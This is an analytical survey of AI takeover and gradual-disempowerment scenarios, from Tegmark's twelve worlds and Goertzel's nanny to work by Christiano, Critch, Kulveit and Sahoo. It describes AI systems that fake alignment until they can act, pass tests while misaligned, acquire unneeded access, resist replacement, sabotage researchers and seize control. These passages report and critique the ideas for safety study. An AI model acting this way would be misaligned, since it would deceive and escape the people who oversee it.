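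Apollo Research found that standard tests failed to separate ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately misaligned. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on good behaviour as evidence of alignment, because it means a misaligned model can pass such tests, as the treacherous turn requires. But because the misalignment was deliberate, the finding doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models, or whether any model now in use is behaving well only until it has a better opportunity.

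The incident provides almost no evidence about decisive strategic advantage. OpenAI stopped the run, but stopping one agent doesn't show that people could stop a superintelligence. People who accept the takeover argument expect weak systems to fail or behave well, so containing today's systems can't refute them. The argument is therefore hard to test while testing is still safe. Its premise about goals is easier to examine. Researchers can give the same model many unrelated tasks, with and without signs of monitoring, and see whether it keeps acquiring access that none of the tasks requires.

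## Catalogues of what the world could look like afterwards, 2014 to 2026

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about whether and how an AI would take control. Other writers soon began to ask what life would be like afterwards. The best-known attempt to answer this is *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark argued that people should decide what they want from AI, since they will build it, instead of asking what will happen as though they could only wait. He described twelve possible worlds, chosen to cover a wide range, and invited readers to rank them.

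### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The columns on who has final authority and whether people can revise the arrangement are inferences from Tegmark's descriptions, since he doesn't classify the scenarios that way. The drawbacks in the last three rows are also inferences, based on the one-sentence definitions in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), published for the institute. An upload is a human mind running on a computer.

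| Scenario | Who has final authority | Do humans survive? | Can they leave or revise it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Property owners on paper, the richest AIs in practice | Yes, though perhaps only for a few millennia | They can move or sell up, but can't challenge the AIs | Nothing prevents poverty, violence or the torture of uploads |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI | Yes | They can change districts but not the ruler | People don't shape their society, and life may feel pointless |
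| Egalitarian utopia | Humans | Yes | Yes | Intelligent robots work as slaves, and someone may eventually create superintelligence |
| Gatekeeper | An AI on superintelligence, humans on everything else | Yes, unless they destroy themselves | Yes, except for the ban on superintelligence | Technology stops advancing at some point forever |
| Protector god | A hidden AI | Yes | No, and many doubt that it exists | The AI permits some suffering and withholds technology to stay hidden |
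| Enslaved god | The people who control the AI | Yes, unless it escapes or they misuse it | The controllers can | The controllers may be terrible, and the AI may suffer |
| Conquerors | One or more AIs | No | No | Everyone dies, possibly for a trivial goal |
| Descendants | AIs | No, they die out gradually | No | Nobody can check that the AIs keep their promises |
| Zookeeper | One AI | Some do | No | The AI runs the zoo for its own purposes |
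| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Yes | Probably not | People lose both their freedom and the benefits of superintelligence |
| Reversion | Humans | Yes | Perhaps, if they can rebuild | People give up modern technology |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | No | No | Humanity kills itself before superintelligence arrives |

Humans survive in nine of Tegmark's twelve worlds. But ordinary people have both advanced technology and full authority over it only in the egalitarian utopia, and he doubts that this world would last.

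### AIs that rule for people's benefit

The benevolent dictator is an AI that works out what would make humans flourish, given the preferences they evolved with, and then provides it. It ends poverty and disease and divides the Earth into sectors for learning, art, parties, wildlife, traditional farming and various religions. Some rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. Each sector can add its own rules, and the AI makes sure every child knows that people are free to move between sectors.

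Moving to another sector doesn't change the rules of the first one. Tegmark imagines two women who become a couple in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. The AI lets them choose between prison and leaving forever, which means losing their friends. Nobody can leave the system as a whole, because everyone wears a bracelet or implant that can watch, sedate or kill them. Tegmark writes that most people approve of the arrangement, but that the dissenters keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. An outsider therefore couldn't learn much from how many people claimed to be content.

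The protector god also tries to make people happy, but it gives more weight to their sense of meaning, so it hides. In the 1930s, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could stop an accidental nuclear war in a way that looked like luck, or give people ideas for inventions in their sleep. To stay hidden, it has to let some preventable suffering happen, much as British codebreakers in the Second World War acted on only some of their warnings about submarine attacks so that Germany wouldn't realize they had broken its codes.

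As Tegmark defines it, the protector god protects people's feeling of control, which is much less than actual control. People who don't know they have a ruler can't ask it to step down. In this respect the protector god is worse than the dictator, whose subjects at least know who makes the rules.

The gatekeeper has the narrowest job, which is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as it can. It might begin by spreading ideas in favour of human self-determination. If researchers still tried to build a superintelligence, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories. Humans would decide everything else. However, if spreading beyond the solar system requires superintelligence, humans might never leave it. The gatekeeper also wouldn't stop them from causing terrible suffering or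 driving themselves extinct.

In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps some humans alive as a curiosity, which takes almost none of its resources. Tegmark also calls Earth under the dictator AI a "highly enriched zoo", but the dictator designs that zoo for its inhabitants. Zoos run by humans exist more for the visitors' happiness than for the pandas', and people living under the zookeeper should expect similar treatment.

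### AI as servant or heir

In the enslaved god scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use its inventions. Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for this by default. The outcome depends on the people in charge, who could abolish poverty or make everyone else their slaves. To be safe, they could use only inventions they understood well enough to build themselves, but their technology would then be less advanced than what a free superintelligence could provide. If rival groups each had such an AI, the group that thought it was ahead might strike first, and the weaker group would be tempted to loosen its AI's restraints to win.

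A single group of controllers would still have to pass its power on safely for a very long time. According to Tegmark, the Catholic Church is the only organization that has survived for two millennia, and people disagree about whether it has kept to its purpose. Suppose new controllers take over every 20 years, and each change has a 1% chance of installing someone disastrous. Over the 10,000 years Tegmark's chapter covers, there would be 500 changes, and the chance that none of them installed someone disastrous would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

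The AI might also suffer. Tegmark considers building one that enjoys its work, one with a pleasant inner world, or one with no consciousness at all. An AI without consciousness could not suffer, but if it escaped and killed everyone, the universe might contain no conscious experience, which Tegmark regards as arguably the worst outcome imaginable.

The descendants scenario develops Moravec's idea of machines as humanity's children. Every human receives a charming robot child that learns from them and adopts their values. The human species ends, either gradually through a worldwide one-child policy or because people are enjoying themselves too much to have children, and its last generation dies happy and proud.

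Tegmark points out that over billions of years this world differs very little from the one in which AIs conquer and kill everyone. The main difference is how the last humans feel. The robots might be pretending to share human values until nobody is left to object. This is a serious practical problem for anyone who thinks conscious and admirable successors would make extinction acceptable, because people have to approve the successors before seeing how they act once humans are gone.

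### A nanny for 200 years

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) had already proposed an AI ruler that would eventually leave. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots. It would suppress dangerous technologies and help end disease and scarcity. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

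Goertzel's argument has five premises: stopping technology from advancing is impractical; as it advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources; humans also become less able to monitor those groups; a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good future on its own; and a permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable. He concludes that people should probably try to build a temporary guardian and use the time to work out what they want. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent the transition forever.

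The time limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because the nanny must give control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. People might help design this successor, but Goertzel's sketch never returns final authority to them.

Critics also dispute the premise that a nanny is easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the same problems. *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's nanny would be superintelligent and hard to control. It proposes a simpler, less alien guardian based on a human mind.

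Goertzel argued that his AI nanny would not seek power for itself, because such behaviour comes from competition between roughly equal AIs and the nanny would have no equals. But instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to resist replacement even when it has no rivals. Making stepping down one of the nanny's goals helps, provided it interprets that goal correctly. Goertzel admitted he had no perfect solution to misinterpretation. His design requires the nanny to stay open to the possibility that it has misunderstood its goals, but it might misunderstand that requirement too.

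### Hanson's competition and Bostrom's leisure

Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky that one AI was unlikely to leap ahead, described a world with no single ruler in *The Age of Em* (2016). Engineers make an em by scanning a particular human brain in detail and running an emulation of it on a computer. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before other human-level AI, and then applies fairly standard economics.

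Copying an em is cheap, so the supply of skilled workers is almost unlimited. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and employers pay $5. Investors can profit by making more copies, and they keep doing so until the wage falls close to $1. Most ems therefore earn little more than the cost of their hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred very productive people. Ordinary humans can't compete for jobs, so those who own investments have to live on them.

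Hanson doesn't think the ems' lives need be miserable, because employers would copy people who like working. But an em that wanted shorter hours would lose its job to a copy that didn't, and no individual em or employer could change that. In 2014 Bostrom raised the darker possibility that competition might eventually favour minds with no consciousness. In either case, people could lose control of the future without any AI having final authority.

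Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) instead assumes that everything goes well. Machines do all the necessary work, society is fair, and people can change their own minds and bodies as they like. Jobs are the first activity to lose their purpose, and others follow, a condition Bostrom calls deep redundancy. People usually expect to fill their free time with exercise, learning and raising children, but a drug could replace the exercise, a change to the brain could replace years of piano practice, and a machine might be a better parent.

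Tegmark's dictatorship has the same difficulty. Its inhabitants can climb rocks and rediscover scientific laws, but they know that the AI could do these things for them. Bostrom replies that much would still be worth having, including pleasure, beauty and activities done for their own sake. People could also set themselves goals with rules, as mountaineers do when they refuse to take a helicopter. Some purposes would depend on other people. If a friend wants you in particular to sing at her wedding, a machine that sings better is no substitute. This is a good answer to the complaint that nothing would be worth doing, but it doesn't show that people would find such purposes as satisfying as curing a disease.

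### What readers wanted, and what the lists leave out

Tegmark also ran an online poll to accompany his book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 respondents, who chose among the twelve scenarios and answered separate questions, such as who should be in control. The poll can't show what the public wants, because the respondents selected themselves and many had presumably come through the book or the institute. A vote for a whole scenario is also hard to interpret, since someone might choose the libertarian utopia for its property rights, its uploaded minds or its lack of a dictator.

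Like many scenario writers, Tegmark doesn't give probabilities for his worlds. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly to provoke thought. Some recent writers do give numbers. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about 58%. Nonplus admits that the 23% depends heavily on gut feeling, but readers can at least see how worried the writer is and argue with the reasons.

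Describing a world doesn't show that it would last. Tegmark questions whether several of his scenarios would last, but not systematically. One can test whether a scenario would last by asking who could end it, whether they would gain from doing so, and what would change even if nobody tried.

### Testing the libertarian utopia

In this world, superintelligent AIs own vast machine zones, some humans live in zones of their own, and everyone respects property rights. The test goes badly:

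1. The AIs could end the arrangement at any time. Tegmark stipulates that nobody else can challenge their power.
2. They would gain land, the one human possession they want to buy. They don't need human labour or customers, so they would lose little by taking it.
3. Gratitude probably wouldn't stop them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects AIs to respect humans for having created them, but Tegmark replies that humans use birth control despite owing their existence to their genes.
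4. Fear of one another might stop them, since an AI that takes a human's land makes its own property less secure. But the AIs could agree to protect only property that belongs to AIs.
5. Even if they obey the law, humans may gradually sell them the land. The AIs are extremely persuasive, and a parent might sell to save a sick child. Humans would rarely be rich enough to buy it back. If they sold half of what remained every thousand years, they would have about a thousandth of it left after ten thousand.

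The libertarian utopia looks more like a stage on the way to human extinction than an end state, because falling birth rates could bring about extinction even without theft or pressure.

Someone might object that societies with many centres of power usually last longer than dictatorships. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) argues from history that a plural world of widely available AI would be safer and freer than one with a single perfect AI, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. But people in past plural societies had fairly similar abilities and needed one another's work. Naam's proposal keeps some of that balance by giving billions of people powerful AI, whereas in Tegmark's version the AIs own themselves and the balance is only among them.

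### Testing the gatekeeper

The gatekeeper scenario is much more stable. Humans might want to end the gatekeeper's ban, but they would have to outwit a superintelligence that was watching for such attempts. The gatekeeper could end the ban itself, but its only goal gives it no reason to. If its designers gave it a goal that survives self-improvement, which is a very large assumption, the ban could last an extremely long time.

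The gatekeeper enforces only the ban on superintelligence, so it would do nothing if the egalitarian utopia turned into something like 1984. A nuclear war could also kill everyone without breaking the ban. The ban's boundary might cause trouble as well, because Tegmark allows human-machine cyborgs in this world. As they became more intelligent, the gatekeeper would have to decide when one of them counted as a superintelligence, and it could end up interfering a great deal despite its minimal job.

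Stability also means that people couldn't lift the ban if they later decided it was a mistake. This is lock-in, a state in which values or power arrangements can no longer be changed. A good arrangement has to last to do much good over 10,000 years, but the same permanence would make a slightly wrong one very harmful.

### Borretti's decision tree

Tegmark's list doesn't show what would have to happen for one world to arise instead of another. The blogger Fernando Borretti tries to supply this. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, starts with six questions and arrives at ten end states:

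- Before superintelligence, an AI could help its user cause human extinction, even by accident (Misuse Doom), or governments could agree to stop development (Butlerian Jihad, after the revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*).
- If superintelligence never arrives, other AI either automates almost every job (Permanent Underclass) or continues to work alongside people (Enduring Complementarity).
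- If it arrives unaligned, it either destroys humanity (Classic Doom) or mostly leaves people alone and goes off to another star (Orion's Arm).
- If it arrives aligned to an impersonal system of values, it prevents rivals and rules alone (The Singleton).
- If it arrives aligned to its operators' intentions, the result depends on how many superintelligences there are: one (The World State), a few (Power Concentration) or many (MAD World).

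Several of Tegmark's worlds are closely related. The benevolent dictator and the gatekeeper are both singletons but have different values, and an enslaved god with one owner becomes a World State if the owner uses it to take over. Borretti also includes futures in which AI takes people's jobs without ever becoming superintelligent, which Tegmark's twelve worlds mostly leave out.

A tree also makes it easier to assign probabilities, although Borretti doesn't assign any. For illustration, suppose that neither misuse nor a ban intervenes, and that someone gives an 80% chance to superintelligence, then 50% to solving alignment, 70% to alignment with an operator's intentions and 30% to there being only one such AI. The chance of a World State is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 8%. A critic can dispute one of the four numbers instead of the whole scenario.

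Some of the end states may not be final. Borretti notes that a ban could fail, which would send humanity back to the start, and that a singleton's values might drift over millions or billions of years. Solving alignment also does not guarantee a good outcome. An AI that correctly followed a utilitarian morality might calculate that 80 kilograms of insects produce more welfare than an 80-kilogram human, and replace people with insects.

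Another tree, *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, therefore judges how good each world is separately from who controls the AI. One of its standards, which a dreadful world could still meet, is that more than half of humans would rather be alive than dead. A stricter one is that people are on average better off than in 2025.

Borretti's tree doesn't distinguish between outcomes in which people can take back lost authority and those in which they can't. A World State whose operator could still restore elections counts the same as one whose operator no longer could. The tree also has no separate branch for a world in which people gradually lose their influence even though every AI does what its operator wants.

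## Loss of control without a takeover, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 several researchers have tried to explain how people could lose their influence without a sudden seizure of power. Like Butler, they start with people giving work to machines because the machines are useful. They disagree about what goes wrong next and how much anyone would notice.

### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and overpowers everyone. The first half of his story depends on machine learning working best on goals that can be measured quickly, because developers search through a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. A political campaign can learn by trial and error how to get Bob's vote, but not whether voting for its candidate would help create the society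 Bob wants.

Christiano expects institutions with powerful AI to get better and better at improving their measures of success, until those measures no longer track what people care about. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes might begin by preventing crimes and later find it easier to suppress complaints. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. When investors tried to do good with those profits, their advisers would convince them that they had succeeded. For a while, people could correct the measures themselves, but as the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to make the corrections and would have to score that AI by some measure too.

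No particular day would mark the loss of control. People would get richer for a while, and well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others economically and militarily.

In the second half of the story, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they would behave well at first, then stop cooperating once a war, cyberattack or natural disaster had left society too weak to recover from many of them failing at once. This could even happen quietly. For example, a general might give an order and find that it has no effect.

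Christiano's story ends in a takeover, which some readers missed. In the comments below the post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording had led a writer at Vox to think that no robot army ever takes control. Christiano agreed that AI would end up controlling military force, perhaps only a year or so after the slow part of the story went wrong, so the slow part could be very short. His median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he thought the whole story less likely than not.

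### Competition with nobody in charge

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes ways humanity could die out without any one person or machine causing it. In the main story, companies buy software that advises managers and soon does their jobs. Companies that keep human managers make decisions more slowly and lose business. The automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. They also sell people many goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims threaten human survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy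 the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep the companies' business. In a faster version, automated organisations win the public over with free houses and cars, and begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year. The ending stays the same, because competition rewards faster production whoever supplies it. He compares this process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Similarly, closing or reforming one dangerous company might achieve little if a rival takes its place. Critch wants researchers to look for ways to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies at once, as well as ways to make each AI safe.

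He also imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons, each promising to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version the AI retaliates automatically, and in the other human officers retaliate on its advice. In both versions, a false alarm triggers retaliation that kills everyone. Having people take the final step gives little protection if they have the same orders and rely on the same faulty information.

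The production story doesn't fully explain why companies run by AI would destroy the oxygen their own shareholders need. A company whose AI really served its shareholders would not do this. Perhaps boards would tell their AI managers to stop consulting them, because consultation was slow and rivals had already given it up. Every board might prefer that all companies consult their boards, but a company that did so alone would be at a disadvantage. This explains how owners could lose oversight, but not why AI managers would go on to kill them, unless the AI was also somewhat misaligned.

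### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most complete account of how people could lose control without AI seizing power, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. But they think another protection may matter more, one that is easy to overlook because every society has always had it. These institutions have always needed people's labour, taxes, attention and obedience, so an institution that treated people badly enough would eventually damage itself.

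AI could remove the protection by supplying what people now supply. This could happen even if laws and voting rights stayed the same and each AI did exactly what its user asked.

About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. People spend what they earn from work on things they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things. If AI did most of the work, labour's share of income could approach zero, as it does in the economist Pascual Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI. Strikes would then lose their force, and unless governments redistributed a great deal of money, consumers would lose much of their influence over what companies produce.

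Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push employers in this direction, as it does in Critch's stories. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI takes only computing power, and employers owe an AI no minimum wage or safe workplace. Students and companies may also stop investing in a skill that they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people and speeds up the change. Wages may give little warning, because in the paper's simplified model they rise in the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

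In culture, the protection was that ideas needed people to spread them. People have adopted harmful beliefs, but a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI can now create and pass on stories, images and arguments, so an idea might spread because machines reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes became moody and hostile and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and these became part of the training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would adopt Sydney's manner after a few lines of prompting.

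The argument about culture is weaker than the one about the economy. An AI-written song still has to please human listeners, so human taste affects which songs succeed. That would change only if AI also became a large part of the audience, or if it became so good at exploiting people's weaknesses that popularity no longer showed what was good for them. AI companions might be an early case of the second, since they offer more patience and affection than most friends can.

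Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in thinking that states became more responsive to ordinary people because they needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to shoot. A government with AI police, AI officials and tax revenue from AI companies would depend on its citizens much less, and might be able to stop a revolt before it began. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant, so they would keep their formal authority but have little real authority.

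In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI would lose their reason to invest in people, much as some oil-rich governments have neglected the education and industries they didn't need. States that live on oil revenue can often do without broad taxation, and they tend to be less responsive to the public.

Norway is a counterexample, because it became rich from oil and stayed a democracy with excellent public services. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that countries should decide who controls AI revenue before most of it arrives. But Norway still needs soldiers, nurses and civil servants. A state with advanced AI might not need people in these jobs, so the history of oil states may make the danger look smaller than it is.

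### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that power in one area of society can do harm in another as easily as it can do good, so people cannot count on government to protect workers from companies, or on public opinion to protect citizens from government. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes.

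Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, it keeps people out of poverty, but they come to depend on its payments when it no longer depends on their taxes. If it also regulates AI propaganda, it gains power over what people hear. These may still be good policies, but they make it much more important for people to keep control of the government.

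Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions that matter. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are more expressive and reach more people than ever but have little influence within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or basic freedom even though the economy looks rich.

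Ordinary market prices could push people from comfort into hardship. As a hypothetical example, a hectare of farmland might earn $1,000 a year growing wheat, and an AI company might offer $20,000 a year to cover it with computers. If enough landowners accept, food becomes scarce and expensive, and firms that supply farmers close for lack of customers. A parliament could prevent this by reserving land for food, so the danger arises only if people have lost political influence as well as purchasing power.

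This step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest part of the argument. A vastly richer economy could feed everyone at trivial cost, so people might survive if even a few powerful owners, officials or AI systems paid for it. Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall.

### A society that breaks down

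Prosperity could hide the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, whereas the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh imagines a society in visible trouble. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts a decisive risk, meaning an abrupt event such as a superintelligence killing everyone, with an accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much harm. Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe requires a single decisive event, so it directs attention away from this possibility.

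Her "perfect storm" thought experiment is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Fakes make rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance is almost everywhere. A society might survive any one of these problems, but they are worse in combination because, for example, people who no longer believe official announcements are harder to protect in a blackout or an epidemic.

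Whether such disruptions accumulate depends on how quickly societies recover. A country that needs two years to recover from a shock can cope with one every five years, but a shock every year would gradually wear it down. Kasirzadeh's diagram shows partial recoveries along a generally worsening path, without dates or magnitudes.

Her account is easier to test than that of Kulveit and colleagues. A long period of order and growth would count against the perfect storm but not against gradual disempowerment, because people might lose control while order and growth continued.

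### An office that stops checking

Sensible choices can lead to a loss of control. Suppose, for example, that staff in a benefits office make mistakes in 10 of every 100 decisions, and an AI makes mistakes in only 4. The office gives the decisions to the AI and has the staff check them. At first the staff catch three quarters of the AI's mistakes, so only 1 decision in 100 is wrong.

The staff no longer decide cases themselves. Suppose that, as a result, they lose 10% of their remaining skill at checking each year. After ten years they have $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of it left. They catch about a quarter of the AI's mistakes, and roughly 3 decisions in 100 are wrong. That is three times as many as at the start, but far fewer than the 10 in 100 that the staff used to get wrong, so the manager never has a reason to regret using AI. But if the AI starts making more mistakes, or parliament wants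 the office to apply a different idea of fairness, few people there will be able to tell whether the AI is doing what it should.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing restores the lost skill. If annual training restores 5% of the original level, the staff still have about 67% of their skill after ten years, and it never falls below 50%. An office could provide such training by having its staff decide some cases without AI, as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

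### Sahoo's model of short-sighted government

Sahoo (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole governments in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises at the expense of slower and larger dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems competing for attention would make this worse. Governments would devote their money and best analysts to emergencies, lose the ability to plan, and rely on AI even more. The AI would keep applying values that people had held decades earlier, which is a form of lock-in.

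The model represents a government's ability to question and change AI recommendations by a number, $C$. In slightly simplified notation:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

$D_t$ is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and it rises as $C$ falls. $U_t$ is 1 in a year when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the yearly loss from full delegation, $\delta$, at 8% and the loss from disuse, $\alpha$, at 9%. A government that delegated everything and never used its own judgment would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year and have about 16% left after ten years.

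In the simulation, governments pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term planning delay it to about 38. Capacity recovers only under a full redesign, which also reserves some decisions for slow human deliberation and limits the use of economic power in politics. Sahoo finds that higher or lower rates of loss change the timing, which ranges from 8 to 50 years, but not the outcome.

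The equation contains only losses. It has no term for training staff, hiring experts or learning from a scandal, so a government's capacity falls as long as AI makes any decisions without human deliberation. Other values of $\delta$ and $\alpha$ change only the speed of the fall. Sahoo also claims that a government with high initial capacity could keep delegation in check, but under this equation its capacity would still fall, only from a higher starting point. The recovery under the full redesign must come from a term that the published equation doesn't include.

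The evidence for the numbers is poor. Sahoo claims that complex skills decline by 10 to 20% a month without practice, but cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, an article whose title is about a different subject and suggests no decline. For the historical test, Sahoo uses American federal budgets and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to about 52% of total federal spending. Those figures imply total federal spending of about $175 billion, but the actual total is several trillion, so the percentages must refer to a much smaller set of programmes.

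AI didn't run the budget in those years either. At most, the figures suggest that governments neglect prevention after a crisis. Sahoo acknowledges that the test covers only one country and that smooth equations can't represent sudden political change. Protecting planning budgets and making sure officials stay in practice may well be good ideas, but the simulation adds almost nothing to the case for them.

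### Evidence from real conversations

Better evidence comes from how people use AI now. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using automated methods that protected users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, lead them to value judgments that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, were also part of this team.

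Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. It was more common when people discussed relationships or their way of life, and it increased over time. Some users asked Claude to write sensitive personal messages and apparently sent them word for word. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. This fits Christiano's worry well, because a company that trained its AI to earn high ratings could make the problem worse while its ratings improved.

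Even at this low rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could have thousands of severe cases daily. But the researchers measured the potential for harm and mostly couldn't see what users did afterwards. The rise over time might partly reflect changes in who uses Claude and what they ask about. Above all, the study covers individuals' beliefs and choices, so it can't test the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues, that companies and governments need people less than they did.

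Testing that claim would require something like a disempowerment index. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several components, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. They do not combine these into an index with scores, and some would be hard to interpret. For instance, laws were becoming more complex long before AI.

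Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge AI recommendations. But challenges might become rarer because people have given up, because they can no longer spot mistakes, or because the AI makes fewer mistakes. An organisation could tell these explanations apart by planting known errors in the AI's output and recording how many its staff catch. It could also check whether anything changes when they object.

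### Would people let it happen?

If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing control and suggest what to do. Shulman made a similar argument in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and undo most of the damage, so the slow decline in the first half of Christiano's story would not last. People would either recover control or lose nearly all of it. These arguments are a serious problem for the first half of the story, which only works if people have no AI whose advice they can trust.

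Honest AI advice is less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because it doesn't remove competition. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year if it and its rivals all keep people in charge, and $8 million if they all automate their decisions. It earns $14 million if it alone automates, and $3 million if it alone keeps people in charge. An honest adviser would tell each owner to automate whatever the others did, and they would all end up with less money and less control. The advisers could also help the owners negotiate a binding agreement, and Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates to represent people's interests. Loyal advice would help a great deal if somebody could enforce the agreement, including between countries.

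Others expect ownership to protect people, because those who own the companies, the land and the computers can live on the profits if AI does all the work. This does little for people who own nothing, and even large owners may lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's wealth grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20%, after 20 years the family is more than two and a half times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen by 93%.

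An investor who held shares in every company and reinvested nearly all the profits could avoid this decline. But owners also depend on courts and police to protect their property, and on managers to tell them the truth. Owners who can't understand what their companies do may end up like the investors in Christiano's story, with large fortunes on paper and little effect on the world. So ownership might protect people's incomes for a long time while giving them much less control than they expect.

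Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these accounts make people far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues only ever makes matters worse, when in reality losses provoke resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, and other opponents have held hunger strikes and tried to poison training data. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier protesters were.

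Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people who expect advanced AI react strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the AI exists. A prediction of gradual disempowerment might then prove false because enough people believed it and acted on it.

This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or happen everywhere at once, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a government that crushes an uprising may come out stronger. Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance and policing could make revolt ineffective. They also warn that countries that limit AI may lose ground to those that don't, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan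 for stopping the process.

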